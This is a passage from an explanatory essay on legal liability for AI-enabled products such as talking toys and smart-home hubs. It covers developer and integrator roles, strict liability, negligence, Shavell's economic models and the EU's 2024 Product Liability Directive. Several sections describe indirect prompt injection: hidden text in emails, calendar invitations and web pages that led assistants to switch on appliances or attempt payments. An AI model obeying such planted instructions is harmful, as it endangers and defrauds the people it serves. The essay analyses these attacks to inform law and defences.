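# Liability and security-by-design duties for products that contain AI models

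## What are AI-enabled products, and who is involved in making and using them?

An AI-enabled product is a device or program that relies on an AI model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. Examples include some smart speakers, cars, talking toys, household robots and office programs. The model may run on the device itself or on a remote server over the internet. The company whose brand is on the product often builds it around a model that someone else trained, which it has either downloaded or bought access to.

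When a kettle catches fire, the injured person can usually seek compensation from its maker, under rules that courts have developed over about a century. Responsibility is harder to assign when a talking device does something dangerous, because the fault may lie in the device, the AI model, a stranger's message or the owner's settings, and a different company or person controls each. Three kinds of law can hold someone responsible for the harm: strict liability for defective products, negligence, and statutes that prescribe safe or secure design. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States use all three but rely on each to different degrees.

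### Who does what

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sells Kumma, a teddy bear that talks with children. In 2025 the bear's default language model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. OpenAI is the *model developer*, the company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. FoloToy is the *integrator*, the company that builds a model into a product and sells the product under its own name. Under most of the relevant laws, the integrator is also the *manufacturer*, a term that covers whoever makes a product or markets it as its own.

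A *deployer* is a business or public body that uses the finished product. For example, the hotel group Marriott agreed in 2018 to put Amazon's Echo speakers in guest rooms at some of its hotels. A private household is a *user*, such as a family that buys Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10 that tells stories, talks freely and can recognise faces (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

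One company can hold several of these roles. Amazon trains its own models, builds them into the Alexa+ assistant, rents servers to other firms that run their own models, and owns a shop that sells competing products. Giella reports that by early December 2026 Amazon had removed AI toys by Miko, Curio and several other brands from that shop, after the advocacy group Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked it to. A retailer can stop selling a product, but it can't control the units already sold.

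Writers use different terms for the parties involved. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a trained model to a particular purpose, which is the integrator's job. The same paper argues that nobody controls the whole chain. Users know best what they will do with a product but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain. A law that put every duty on one party would therefore make it liable for things it could neither know about nor control.

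Compensation law often sets blame aside. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of several liable companies. The company that paid then has *recourse*, a right to recover a share from the others. The rule makes one company pay for another's mistake, which is accepted because the alternative is to make an injured person trace the fault through a chain of contracts.

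### How a model gets into a product

An integrator has three usual routes. It can send each request over the internet to the developer's servers, through a connection that programmers call an API. It can put a complete model on the device. Or it can download a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that fix how the model behaves, and adapt them to its purpose. The routes overlap, since an adapted model can also run on the device, and contracts can shift the details, but control usually falls out like this:

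| | Called over the internet | Run on the device | Adapted from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the conversations | The developer and the integrator | Nobody outside the home, unless the device sends data out | Whoever runs the servers, usually the integrator |
| Who can change the model | The developer; the integrator mostly controls the instructions and filters around it | Whoever holds the weights: the integrator, or a developer that licenses a locked copy | The integrator |
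| Who can update it after sale | The developer, at any time | The integrator, if the device accepts updates | The integrator; the developer's newer versions arrive only if the integrator installs them |
| Who can switch it off | The developer or the integrator | The user, or the integrator through an update | The integrator; the developer cannot recall copies |

Kumma reached OpenAI's models over the internet, so OpenAI could cut off its access. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies, according to Michigan Public's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Testers from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, had reported that the bear discussed sexual matters and explained how to find and light matches. The suspension seems to have been short. Before the end of the month, Landymore found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models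 on the web page where Kumma's owners choose the bear's model, though neither company answered when asked whether access was officially back. PIRG had also tested the bear on a model from Mistral, a French developer. An integrator with two suppliers may therefore be able to carry on when one cuts it off, and Kumma's customers also had a say in which model it used.

A model developer can only cut off access for uses it knows about. Futurism reports that when PIRG tried to sign up for developer access, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

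*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that firms building on someone else's AI services also often have little view of what happens upstream. Households that use the products see even less. Amazon says it routes each Alexa+ request to the model that suits it best, choosing from a group that includes its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. When CNBC reported in February 2025 that Claude was handling most of the questions, Amazon replied that Nova had handled more than 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*. An Amazon spokesperson added that the difference did not matter to customers, but it would matter to a customer who had to work out whose model had given a dangerous answer.

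Models that run wholly on the device are rarer for open-ended conversation, because a large model needs more computing power than a toy or speaker has. Commercial products mostly do only part of the processing on the device. Miko told NPR that its robot processes all visual data locally and never sends it to the cloud. The newest Echo speakers handle some speech, audio and image processing on Amazon's own chips, AWS says, and reach larger models through the cloud. Researchers are trying to go further. *AdaHome* (2026) is an experimental smart-home assistant that runs on small local language models and must interpret remarks such as "I'm shivering" or "make sure nobody can get in", which name no device. With a system like that, no outside company sees the remark or can step in when the model picks the wrong appliance.

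For the third route, some developers, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, release complete models, and integrators can download models of this kind from online libraries such as Hugging Face. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model a downstream developer, but acknowledges that the term has no generally accepted definition. The label matters legally because of *substantial modification*, a change after sale large enough for the law to treat the product as new and the person who made the change as its manufacturer. Under the EU AI Act's version of this rule, a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

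### Five ways such a product can cause harm

Some failures have nothing to do with AI. A factory password that the maker never changed, or an unencrypted connection, lets an intruder into a smart speaker as easily as into a baby monitor. In 2015 two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee through flaws in its entertainment system. An *ordinary security flaw* like these usually comes from an identifiable piece of faulty code, which a programmer can repair once someone reports the flaw. Companies that want such reports publish a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, which explains how to report a flaw and what the company will do next.

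There is no similarly simple fix for *indirect prompt injection*, an attack in which a model reads material containing hidden text and treats that text as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of an email as one stream of words, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which words it should obey. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this attack on assistants built on Google's Gemini model, using only their own accounts. They planted text in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, then asked the assistant ordinary questions about them. Among the 14 attacks that worked, one turned on a boiler and another opened the windows of a flat.

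The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. That figure covers only the scenarios they chose to study, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added defences, including extra confirmation from the user before sensitive actions. With defences in place, the researchers rated the remaining risk as very low to medium. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* called attacks of this type "exceedingly rare" at the time. They have since appeared outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections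 Inside Phishing Emails*, reported a similar finding by the firm Barracuda. It is much less clear whether device-security law covers this kind of attack than whether it covers a bad password.

A product can also cause harm without an attacker. In November 2026 the BBC tested a £75 plush toy, on sale in the UK for children as young as three. When a reporter asked it to define a word related to sex, the toy responded as though she had spoken of wanting to die and advised her to call the emergency services (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). The most likely cause is that it misheard her. Speech recognisers make occasional mistakes even when they work as designed, so the toy may have been unfit for a three-year-old without having a "bug". The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and companies it suspected of making it, but could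 not identify the manufacturer. A parent with a claim would also start without knowing who made the toy.

A *model update can change a product's behaviour after sale*. FoloToy responded to the Kumma reports with a week of review and new safety rules, which it sent out through its cloud system. The choice of models also changed that month, so a bear already sold could behave differently without anyone having touched it. The change was meant to make the toy safer, but *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how a flaw in a developer's update could spread to many products because firms along the chain communicate badly or not at all. The paper infers this risk from the structure of the industry, not from a count of accidents, but an integrator may well have tested its product carefully against a model that the product no longer uses.

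The last stage is the *end of support*. The *support period* is the time during which the manufacturer supplies security updates. After it ends, a device can keep working, but newly discovered flaws go unfixed. A product that depends on a remote model can also stop working altogether. In December 2024, Embodied, the American maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing and warned families that the robot could not function without the company's cloud service.

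### Three kinds of law

*Strict liability* is a duty to compensate people for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. A product has a *defect* if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, so an injured person may be able to claim against the model's developer as well as the integrator.

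*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It too applies after the harm, but a court examines the company's conduct, including what it knew, what it tested, which precautions it skipped and what they would have cost. A careful company can win even though its product hurt someone. People who didn't make the product can also be liable for negligence, such as a hotel that kept a device in its rooms after learning that it was dangerous.

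A *design-duty statute* requires specified safety or security measures before sale or during the support period. A regulator does most of the enforcing and can act before anyone is hurt. New EU toy rules, for example, require makers to assess the mental-health risks of connected toys, as Stan reports. However, fines go to the state, and the statute may give an injured person no claim for money. California and New York have gone beyond design duties and adopted temporary bans on selling certain chatbot toys for children. California's four-year ban starts on 1 January 2027 and New York's five-year ban on 22 February.

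### A fire in a home

Suppose an integrator sells a home hub, a device that runs household appliances and carries out errands on voice command. The hub uses a developer's model over the internet. Someone sends the resident a message containing hidden text. The hub's assistant reads the message, treats the text as an instruction and switches on an appliance, and a fire follows. The resident loses €300,000 through injury, €80,000 in property, €5,000 in destroyed personal data, and €15,000 that the assistant transferred to a fraudster.

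The total is €400,000, but a lawyer would treat the four sums separately because the law does not protect against all four losses equally. Protection against injury is strongest nearly everywhere. The €15,000 is *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage, and many legal systems are reluctant to compensate it.

The fire is hypothetical, but the steps before it are less so. Nassi and colleagues were able to reach a boiler, and the websites Zscaler described sought payments. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), customers already use the assistant to control smart-home devices and book services. Which company would owe which sum depends on the legal regime. The hub is in a private home, so the resident is a user. If a landlord or care home had installed it, that organisation would be a deployer and might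 also have to pay.

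## How does each kind of rule push a manufacturer towards a safer product, and does liability work in practice?

The integrator of the home hub chose its safeguards long before the fire. It could have made the assistant ask for confirmation before switching on an appliance, though this would have taken engineering time and tried customers' patience. Economists who study accident law ask whether the prospect of paying for harm would lead a company to take such a precaution. Their answer depends on the legal rule and, even more, on how often victims receive compensation.

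### How much care is enough

The best-known formula for reasonable care in negligence law comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had left the afternoon before, and two nearby tugs could have kept it afloat if anyone aboard had noticed the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

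Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since attendants have to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

P multiplied by L is the *expected harm*, the average loss over many similar cases. A 1% chance of a €1m fire is an expected harm of €10,000. Because a precaution rarely eliminates a danger, economists compare its cost with the amount by which it reduces expected harm. Giving each device its own password, for example, clearly passes this test, because it costs very little and intruders routinely try factory passwords. Precautions against indirect prompt injection are much harder to judge. Nobody has a good figure for P, and the burden includes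 lost usefulness, because people buy an assistant so that they don't have to approve every step.

### Two rules, similar care, different prices

Under strict liability a court need not compare B with PL, because a company that must pay for all the harm its products cause saves money by adopting every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence a company adopts the same precautions because it owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care if courts make no mistakes and victims recover in full, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

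Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out the ideal precaution and find out what the company did, so the standard leaves out any care that the court can't observe. A judge can easily check whether a toy shipped with an unencrypted connection, but will find it far harder to check how diligently the integrator searched for questions that would make the toy talk about matches. A company that cuts corners on that search may escape liability.

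A company that isn't sure how a court will judge its conduct may take more care than the harm justifies, because a little extra care costs little and helps protect it against a wrong finding. Shavell notes that this result holds when courts' errors are fairly small. They may be larger for AI models, because accepted testing practice is still unsettled.

Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much of a risky product gets sold. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates this with taxis. Even careful drivers hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe those pedestrians nothing, so fares leave out the cost of the accidents, people take more rides, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents and people take fewer rides. The same applies to any product that remains somewhat dangerous after its maker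 has taken reasonable care, which fairly describes a device that runs on a language model.

When the victim is also the customer, unlike someone hit by a taxi, the outcome depends on what customers know about the risk. Shavell's example is food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty one loses customers and liability is unnecessary. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so without liability no restaurant spends more. Strict liability and negligence both solve that problem. If diners misjudge even the average, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the cost of the risk even if they haven't thought about it.

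Most buyers of smart speakers probably belong in the last two groups. Nothing on the box shows how well the maker protects its update server or how the assistant responds to hidden instructions in an email.

Strict liability has its own drawback for durable goods. In Shavell's example, the owner of a power lawn mower has less reason to mow sparingly if the maker will pay for any accident. The owner of a hub similarly decides whether to connect it to the oven and whether to let it make bank transfers. Courts can refuse or reduce payment to a careless victim, but that affects only how carefully people use a product, not how much. Shavell proved that when both sides' conduct affects the risk, no liability rule based on care alone gives both the right incentives.

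Outside product cases, American courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would make strict liability harder to apply to a risky activity as it became more common, which would disadvantage anyone hurt by a common household robot.

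### One security measure under three rules

Suppose an integrator sells 100,000 hubs and can add a security measure for €2m across the whole product line. The measure would cut the expected harm to users from €5m to €1m. It prevents €4m of harm for €2m, so it passes Hand's test and would leave the company and its users better off overall. Let p be the share of harm for which victims recover money.

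Under strict liability the company expects to pay €5p million without the measure and €(2 + p) million with it, so adopting the measure saves money only if p is above 50%. Under negligence it still expects to pay €5p million without the measure, but with it the company spends €2 million and owes victims nothing. Adopting the measure then saves money if p is above 40%.

| Share of harm recovered | Company's cost without the measure | Cost with it, strict liability | Cost with it, negligence | Who adopts it? |
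|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €1.5m | €2.3m | €2m | Nobody |
| 45% | €2.25m | €2.45m | €2m | Only the company under negligence |
| 60% | €3m | €2.6m | €2m | Both |

Negligence does better at 45% because a company that takes care is not liable at all. That advantage depends on how courts measure the harm. They may make a careless company pay for the whole €5m, or only for the €4m that the missing precaution would have prevented. On the narrower measure, the company compares 4p with 2, and the threshold rises to 50%, the same as under strict liability. Shavell uses the wider measure in his 2005 survey, mainly because courts often lack the information to calculate the narrower one.

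Negligence is also cheaper for the company. If victims recover in full, strict liability adds €30 to the cost of each hub: €20 for the measure and €10 for the harm that remains. Negligence adds only the €20, and fire victims bear the other €10.

Now suppose there is no liability, but a design-duty statute requires the measure and sets a €15m fine for failing to comply. (Actual fines vary, and many depend on the company's turnover.) The company complies if €15m multiplied by the chance of a fine exceeds the measure's €2m cost, so the chance must be above about 13%. The value of p doesn't affect this calculation, which is the statute's great advantage when victims seldom recover. But a regulator that oversees thousands of products would find it hard to make a fine that likely.

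The example assumes that the company knows all these figures and cares only about average cost, and that courts and regulators never make mistakes. It leaves out legal fees, which companies often have to pay even when they win, and reputation, which can lead a company to act without any legal threat, as FoloToy did after the bad publicity about its bear. It also leaves out sales bans. If the hub earns €40m in profit, a 5% chance that a regulator will take it off the market costs the company as much on average as the measure does.

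### What keeps victims from recovering

The share p would be 100% only if every victim found the right company, sued it and collected. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) includes two of the obstacles to this. In that model, a company takes care as though the harm were only the amount it could afford to pay, multiplied by the chance that anyone will sue.

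Victims are unlikely to sue when they can't find the maker, as with the plush toy that the BBC tested, or can't tell which product caused the loss. Someone whose money or data is stolen may have used a dozen connected products, any of which could have leaked the password. Those who do sue may lose, because a court generally holds a company liable only if the likelihood that it caused the loss is above 50%. If the leak is equally likely to have come from any of three manufacturers, the likelihood for each is about 33%, so none of them pays, even though one of them was responsible.

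The law could instead make each company pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentive if courts can estimate the likelihoods. American courts have sometimes used each maker's market share as the estimate when nobody could tell whose product had injured whom. Market share is a poor guide when one maker's product is much more secure than another's.

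Small losses spread over many people also go uncompensated. If the €5m in the example were spread evenly over the 100,000 hubs, each household would lose €50, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that. A class action can combine such claims, but each household still receives little, and much of the money goes on legal costs.

Some companies have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the €5m of expected harm is a 5% chance of a disaster costing €100m, which the measure would cut to 1%. A company with €30m in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is at most €1.5m, and the €2m measure would cost it more than it saves even if every victim sues successfully. Under strict liability, the company would need more than €50m in assets for the measure to save more than it costs. A company that has closed, like the maker of the Moxie robot, can offer little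 compensation to anyone hurt afterwards. Liability insurance can change this if the insurer checks the customer's security and sets the premium accordingly.

The law can respond by making a richer company liable as well. Shavell gives the example of a large contractor that must pay for accidents caused by its small subcontractor and so has reason to supervise the work. A model developer could similarly be made liable for harm caused by a small toymaker, although it would need a way to see what the toymaker does.

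But two liable companies don't always produce more care than one. Suppose the developer and the integrator each bear half of the harm under strict liability, and only the integrator can install the €2m measure. At full recovery, the integrator pays €2.5m without the measure and €2.5m with it (€2m plus half of the remaining €1m), so it has no financial reason to install it. At any lower rate of recovery, it loses money by doing so. Under negligence, if the developer has been careful, the integrator alone bears the full €5m for failing to take care, so it installs the measure. Shavell's survey finds more generally that, when an accident has several causes, splitting strict liability weakens each party's incentive to take care unless the parties coordinate. Developers and integrators can coordinate by contract, so the problem is less serious for them than for companies that have no dealings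 with each other.

In theory, liability is most useful when a product harms strangers, but it has hardly any force in practice when the harm comes from hijacked devices. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who are not its customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because the company does not lose sales as a result. In October 2016 attackers used the Mirai malware to take over many thousands of cameras and video recorders and disrupt access to Twitter, Netflix and other sites. Most of the cameras' owners noticed nothing and had no reason to buy a better camera next time. But a victim of such an attack would have to sue dozens of manufacturers, each of whose products contributed a small share of the traffic.

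In all the hijacking cases, and in the hub fire, a criminal directly causes the harm. Victims can rarely reach the criminal, so they turn to the company whose product let the criminal in. Courts have long limited liability for events that seem too freakish or too remote from the company's fault, and a defendant can argue that a stranger's crime is such an event. Shavell warns that excusing companies for accidents that nobody could foresee gives them less reason to find out what could happen. It is now harder to call an attack through a calendar invitation a freak event, because Nassi and colleagues have described the method in public.

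In principle, a court could make up for all this by raising damages. If only a quarter of victims recover damages, awards of four times the harm would give the company the right incentive. But the court would have to know how many victims never came forward, and those victims would still receive nothing.

### When rules set in advance do better

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether officials or companies know more about it, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Ability to pay and the likelihood of a suit clearly favour regulation of connected products. Cost often favours liability, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check products that would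 never have hurt anyone.

A manufacturer normally understands its own product better than a regulator does. In the 1983 model, the regulator can't see how dangerous each company's product is, so it has to set one standard for every company based on the average risk. The maker of a talking lamp would then spend too much on security, and the maker of a door lock too little. Liability avoids this because each company weighs the danger of its own product.

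Shavell then extends the model to a risk that the regulator understands and the companies don't. If companies underestimate the risk, liability alone leads to too little safety. Something similar may happen when a company buys an AI model from a supplier. A toymaker knows its toy but may know very little about the weaknesses of the model inside, while a security agency that receives reports about many products could spot a flaw they share. It is doubtful that agencies have this advantage over model developers, who hold the models and most of the test results.

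Shavell usually prefers to combine a statutory standard with liability. The statute sets a minimum, and liability gives the makers of riskier products a reason to go beyond it. The minimum can then be lower than it would need to be without liability. In the hub example, strict liability with a recovery rate of 30% is too weak by itself to make the company adopt the measure. If the company also faces a €15m fine, a chance of just over 5% of being fined is enough, compared with 13% for the fine alone. If victims almost never recover damages, however, liability adds almost nothing, and the incentive has to come from the statutory standard.

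In the model, companies have to meet the standard before they may do business. A fine is a weaker instrument, because a company with €1m in the bank cannot pay a €15m fine any more than it can pay a €15m judgment. So for small sellers, the power to keep a product off the market probably matters more than the size of the maximum fine.

### Did product liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell collected the evidence for the United States, where they estimate that lawyers filed nearly 79,000 product liability cases in 2006. They cite the legal scholar George Priest, who compared accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s with the rapid growth in product lawsuits over those decades and found no discernible effect on accidents. Studies of small private aircraft, cars and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough also found no measurable gain in safety from liability.

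Their explanation is that other pressures had already produced most of the safety gains. Drivers avoid cars with a bad reputation, and regulators set standards for brakes, seat belts and fuel tanks. According to one study they cite, car safety rules saved as many as 9,200 lives between 1975 and 1978. But an economist who examined the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees toys and household goods, thought its rules probably had only a small effect.

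Polinsky and Shavell weigh this modest benefit against legal costs. In the surveys they reviewed, injured people typically received between 37 and 57 cents of each dollar that defendants paid. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products that face strong market pressure and regulation.

The researchers partly acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Priest's figures covered broad categories of accidents, many of them unrelated to defective products, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also tested whether more litigation brought more safety, without comparing a world with product liability to one without it. A company might respond strongly to the first credible threat of a lawsuit and hardly at all to the hundredth.

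The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They opened by complaining that even people unmoved by the usual attacks on product liability dismiss it as "second-rate regulation or insurance". They argued that the cited sources didn't show that liability has no effect on safety, and that a few studies of a few industries could not support such a general conclusion. They also objected to judging product liability only by accident rates and costs. In their view, it gives an injured person the right to hold a wrongdoer to account, and that right has value even when the lawsuit makes nobody else safer.

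On the first argument, Goldberg and Zipursky make a strong point about how thin the evidence is, though Polinsky and Shavell had said that their article was not an immediate call to change the law. Accident statistics could not settle the second argument, because it is partly about what law is for.

The "uneasy case" applies poorly to software. Polinsky and Shavell say market pressure may not make even a popular product safe if the harm is infrequent, hard to attribute or long delayed, and harm from security flaws is often all three. They also expect liability to be more useful for products that sell in small numbers, because journalists and regulators give them less attention. An unbranded AI toy is one such product, whereas a dangerous fault in Amazon's Alexa+ would be news within hours. On their reasoning, lawsuits would improve safety more for the toy, although its victims are also less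 likely to find someone to sue.

### What liability does to new products

A company can also reduce its liability by not making the product. According to a review of the evidence published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, courts find innovations harder to judge than existing technologies. A new product may be safer overall but bring an unfamiliar kind of risk, and if courts punish unfamiliar risks more heavily, companies will stay with existing products. Self-driving cars are an obvious example of a product that courts might treat this way.

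Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Up to a moderate level, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. At very high levels the relationship reversed. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. A plausible reason is that companies redesigned products to make them safer. Because the study compares different firms, other differences between them may explain part of the result. It also covers physical goods from before the consumer internet, so we can't tell from it whether liability would raise or lower a software company's research spending.

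The closest studied parallel to a model developer and an integrator is the supplier and maker of a medical implant. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon, after the implant's maker went bankrupt. Silicone breast implants led to another wave of claims. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting in polymers didn't change noticeably, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their market.

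A model developer that earns a few cents from each toy might make the same calculation as DuPont and refuse to serve toymakers. Toymakers would be hurt less than implant makers were if they could download another model and run it themselves, because implant makers had no such easy substitute. It is also less clear that a refusal would be a loss, since Galasso and Luo counted patents, not injuries, and a supplier that withdraws from talking toys for three-year-olds may be preventing harm. Their study does show that a rule aimed at a supplier can mainly affect other companies' products.

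### Making companies tell people about breaches

None of these studies measures security. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of law, breach-notification statutes, which require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and most other American states followed over the next few years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used this staggered timing to compare states that had such a law with states that didn't yet. They measured identity theft from consumers' reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. On average, adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

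Reported thefts are an imperfect measure and may understate the benefit, because people who receive a warning letter may be more likely to notice a theft and report it. Companies that operate nationally may also have improved their security everywhere once one large state acted, which would narrow the difference between states. On the other hand, some of the reduction may come from customers who cancelled their cards after a warning, which could reduce thefts even if the companies' security had not improved.

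This result applies to connected products better than the accident studies do, because the harm involves data, a criminal causes it directly, and victims would otherwise struggle to find the source. With a notice, they know where to look and could recover compensation for a larger share of the harm. Notices help only with incidents that the company itself detects and that the law counts as a breach. When an assistant follows a hidden instruction and sends €15,000 to a fraudster, the payment may look like an ordinary request from the owner in the company's records.

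## When is a company strictly liable for defective software or AI?

Strict liability influences a company only if victims can win, which depends on what the law counts as a product and how much they have to prove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes both. It replaces a product liability directive from 1985, when few household products contained software. Each member state has to write the new directive into national law before anyone can use it to sue a company. A court hearing the resident's claim over the home hub fire would work through the new law in roughly the order below.

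### Is the product new enough?

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and Article 21 keeps earlier ones under the 1985 rules. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU for distribution, consumption or use, and EU product law normally applies this test to each unit separately. A hub that reached a wholesaler in November 2026 and the resident's kitchen in January therefore comes under the old rules, while an identical hub first supplied after 8 December comes under the new ones.

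The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the start of the new rules a day earlier, to 9 December. The 2024 text covered only products placed on the market after 9 December, while the 1985 rules still applied only to products placed there before that day, so neither would have covered a hub supplied on 9 December itself.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product is placed on the market, so both sets of rules will apply until late 2036. It is unclear which rules apply when a hub from 2025 receives a new AI model in 2027. The old rules still cover the hub unless the change is a substantial modification. But the model is software supplied after the new rules' start date, so a claimant could argue that the new rules cover it as a product in its own right.

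### Is it a product?

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item, and the definition includes software. AI systems are software. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, add that software is a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. The hub and the remote model behind it are therefore both products.

Small firms get no exemption. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, warns Austrian businesses that anyone who offers an app, plug-in or AI tool commercially will be liable without fault, as kettle manufacturers already are. Januschewsky has a personal interest, as the developer of an app that was about to have its first outside testers.

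Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Free software doesn't automatically qualify, because a business can supply software commercially without charging for it. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services would probably struggle to use the exclusion. A volunteer project would qualify, but an integrator that built the project's model into a hub would still be liable for the model's defects.

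The recitals also exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, which could complicate claims over what a chatbot tells its users. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for aching joints. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could rely on that ruling if a user is harmed by following its advice. The user could reply that a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, whereas a newspaper only carries the advice. I expect the user's argument to have the better chance, but no court has tested it under the new directive. The hub case avoids this dispute because the hub itself switched on the appliance.

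### Is it defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court asks what the public may reasonably expect, not what a particular person expected, and must consider all the circumstances.

Several of the listed circumstances are relevant to AI-enabled products. The court considers the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect, so the hub's maker has to think about the oven too. It also considers safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the needs of the intended users, who include children as young as three for the plush toy that the BBC tested. A product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smart smoke alarm, may be defective because it failed to prevent that damage.

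The court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. So if the hub lights the oven unexpectedly, the integrator can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed it to do so.

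This test is still hard to apply to AI models. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that products with AI components show "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). Negligence law has standards for how people and companies should behave, but product law has none for how things should behave. An expert can find a kettle's bad wiring at any time by opening it, but an AI assistant might obey hidden text only once in 10,000 messages, and no rule sets how low that rate must be.

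A claimant can often avoid the difficulty by criticising the design around the model. The hub was designed to let a stranger's message switch on a heating appliance without asking the resident, and the extra confirmations that Google added to its Gemini assistants suggest a practical alternative. Article 7 prevents a court from finding a defect solely because a better version exists, so the claimant would have to show that the hub was too dangerous even as first sold. The plush toy is a harder case because the claimant would have to argue that a toy that mishears so often shouldn't be sold for three-year-olds at all.

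Products that share a model also share its weaknesses. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a national court could treat any pacemaker from a series with a potential fault as defective, without proof that the individual device had the fault. But patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive, and a court may be less generous to the owner of a home hub.

### Is the damage covered?

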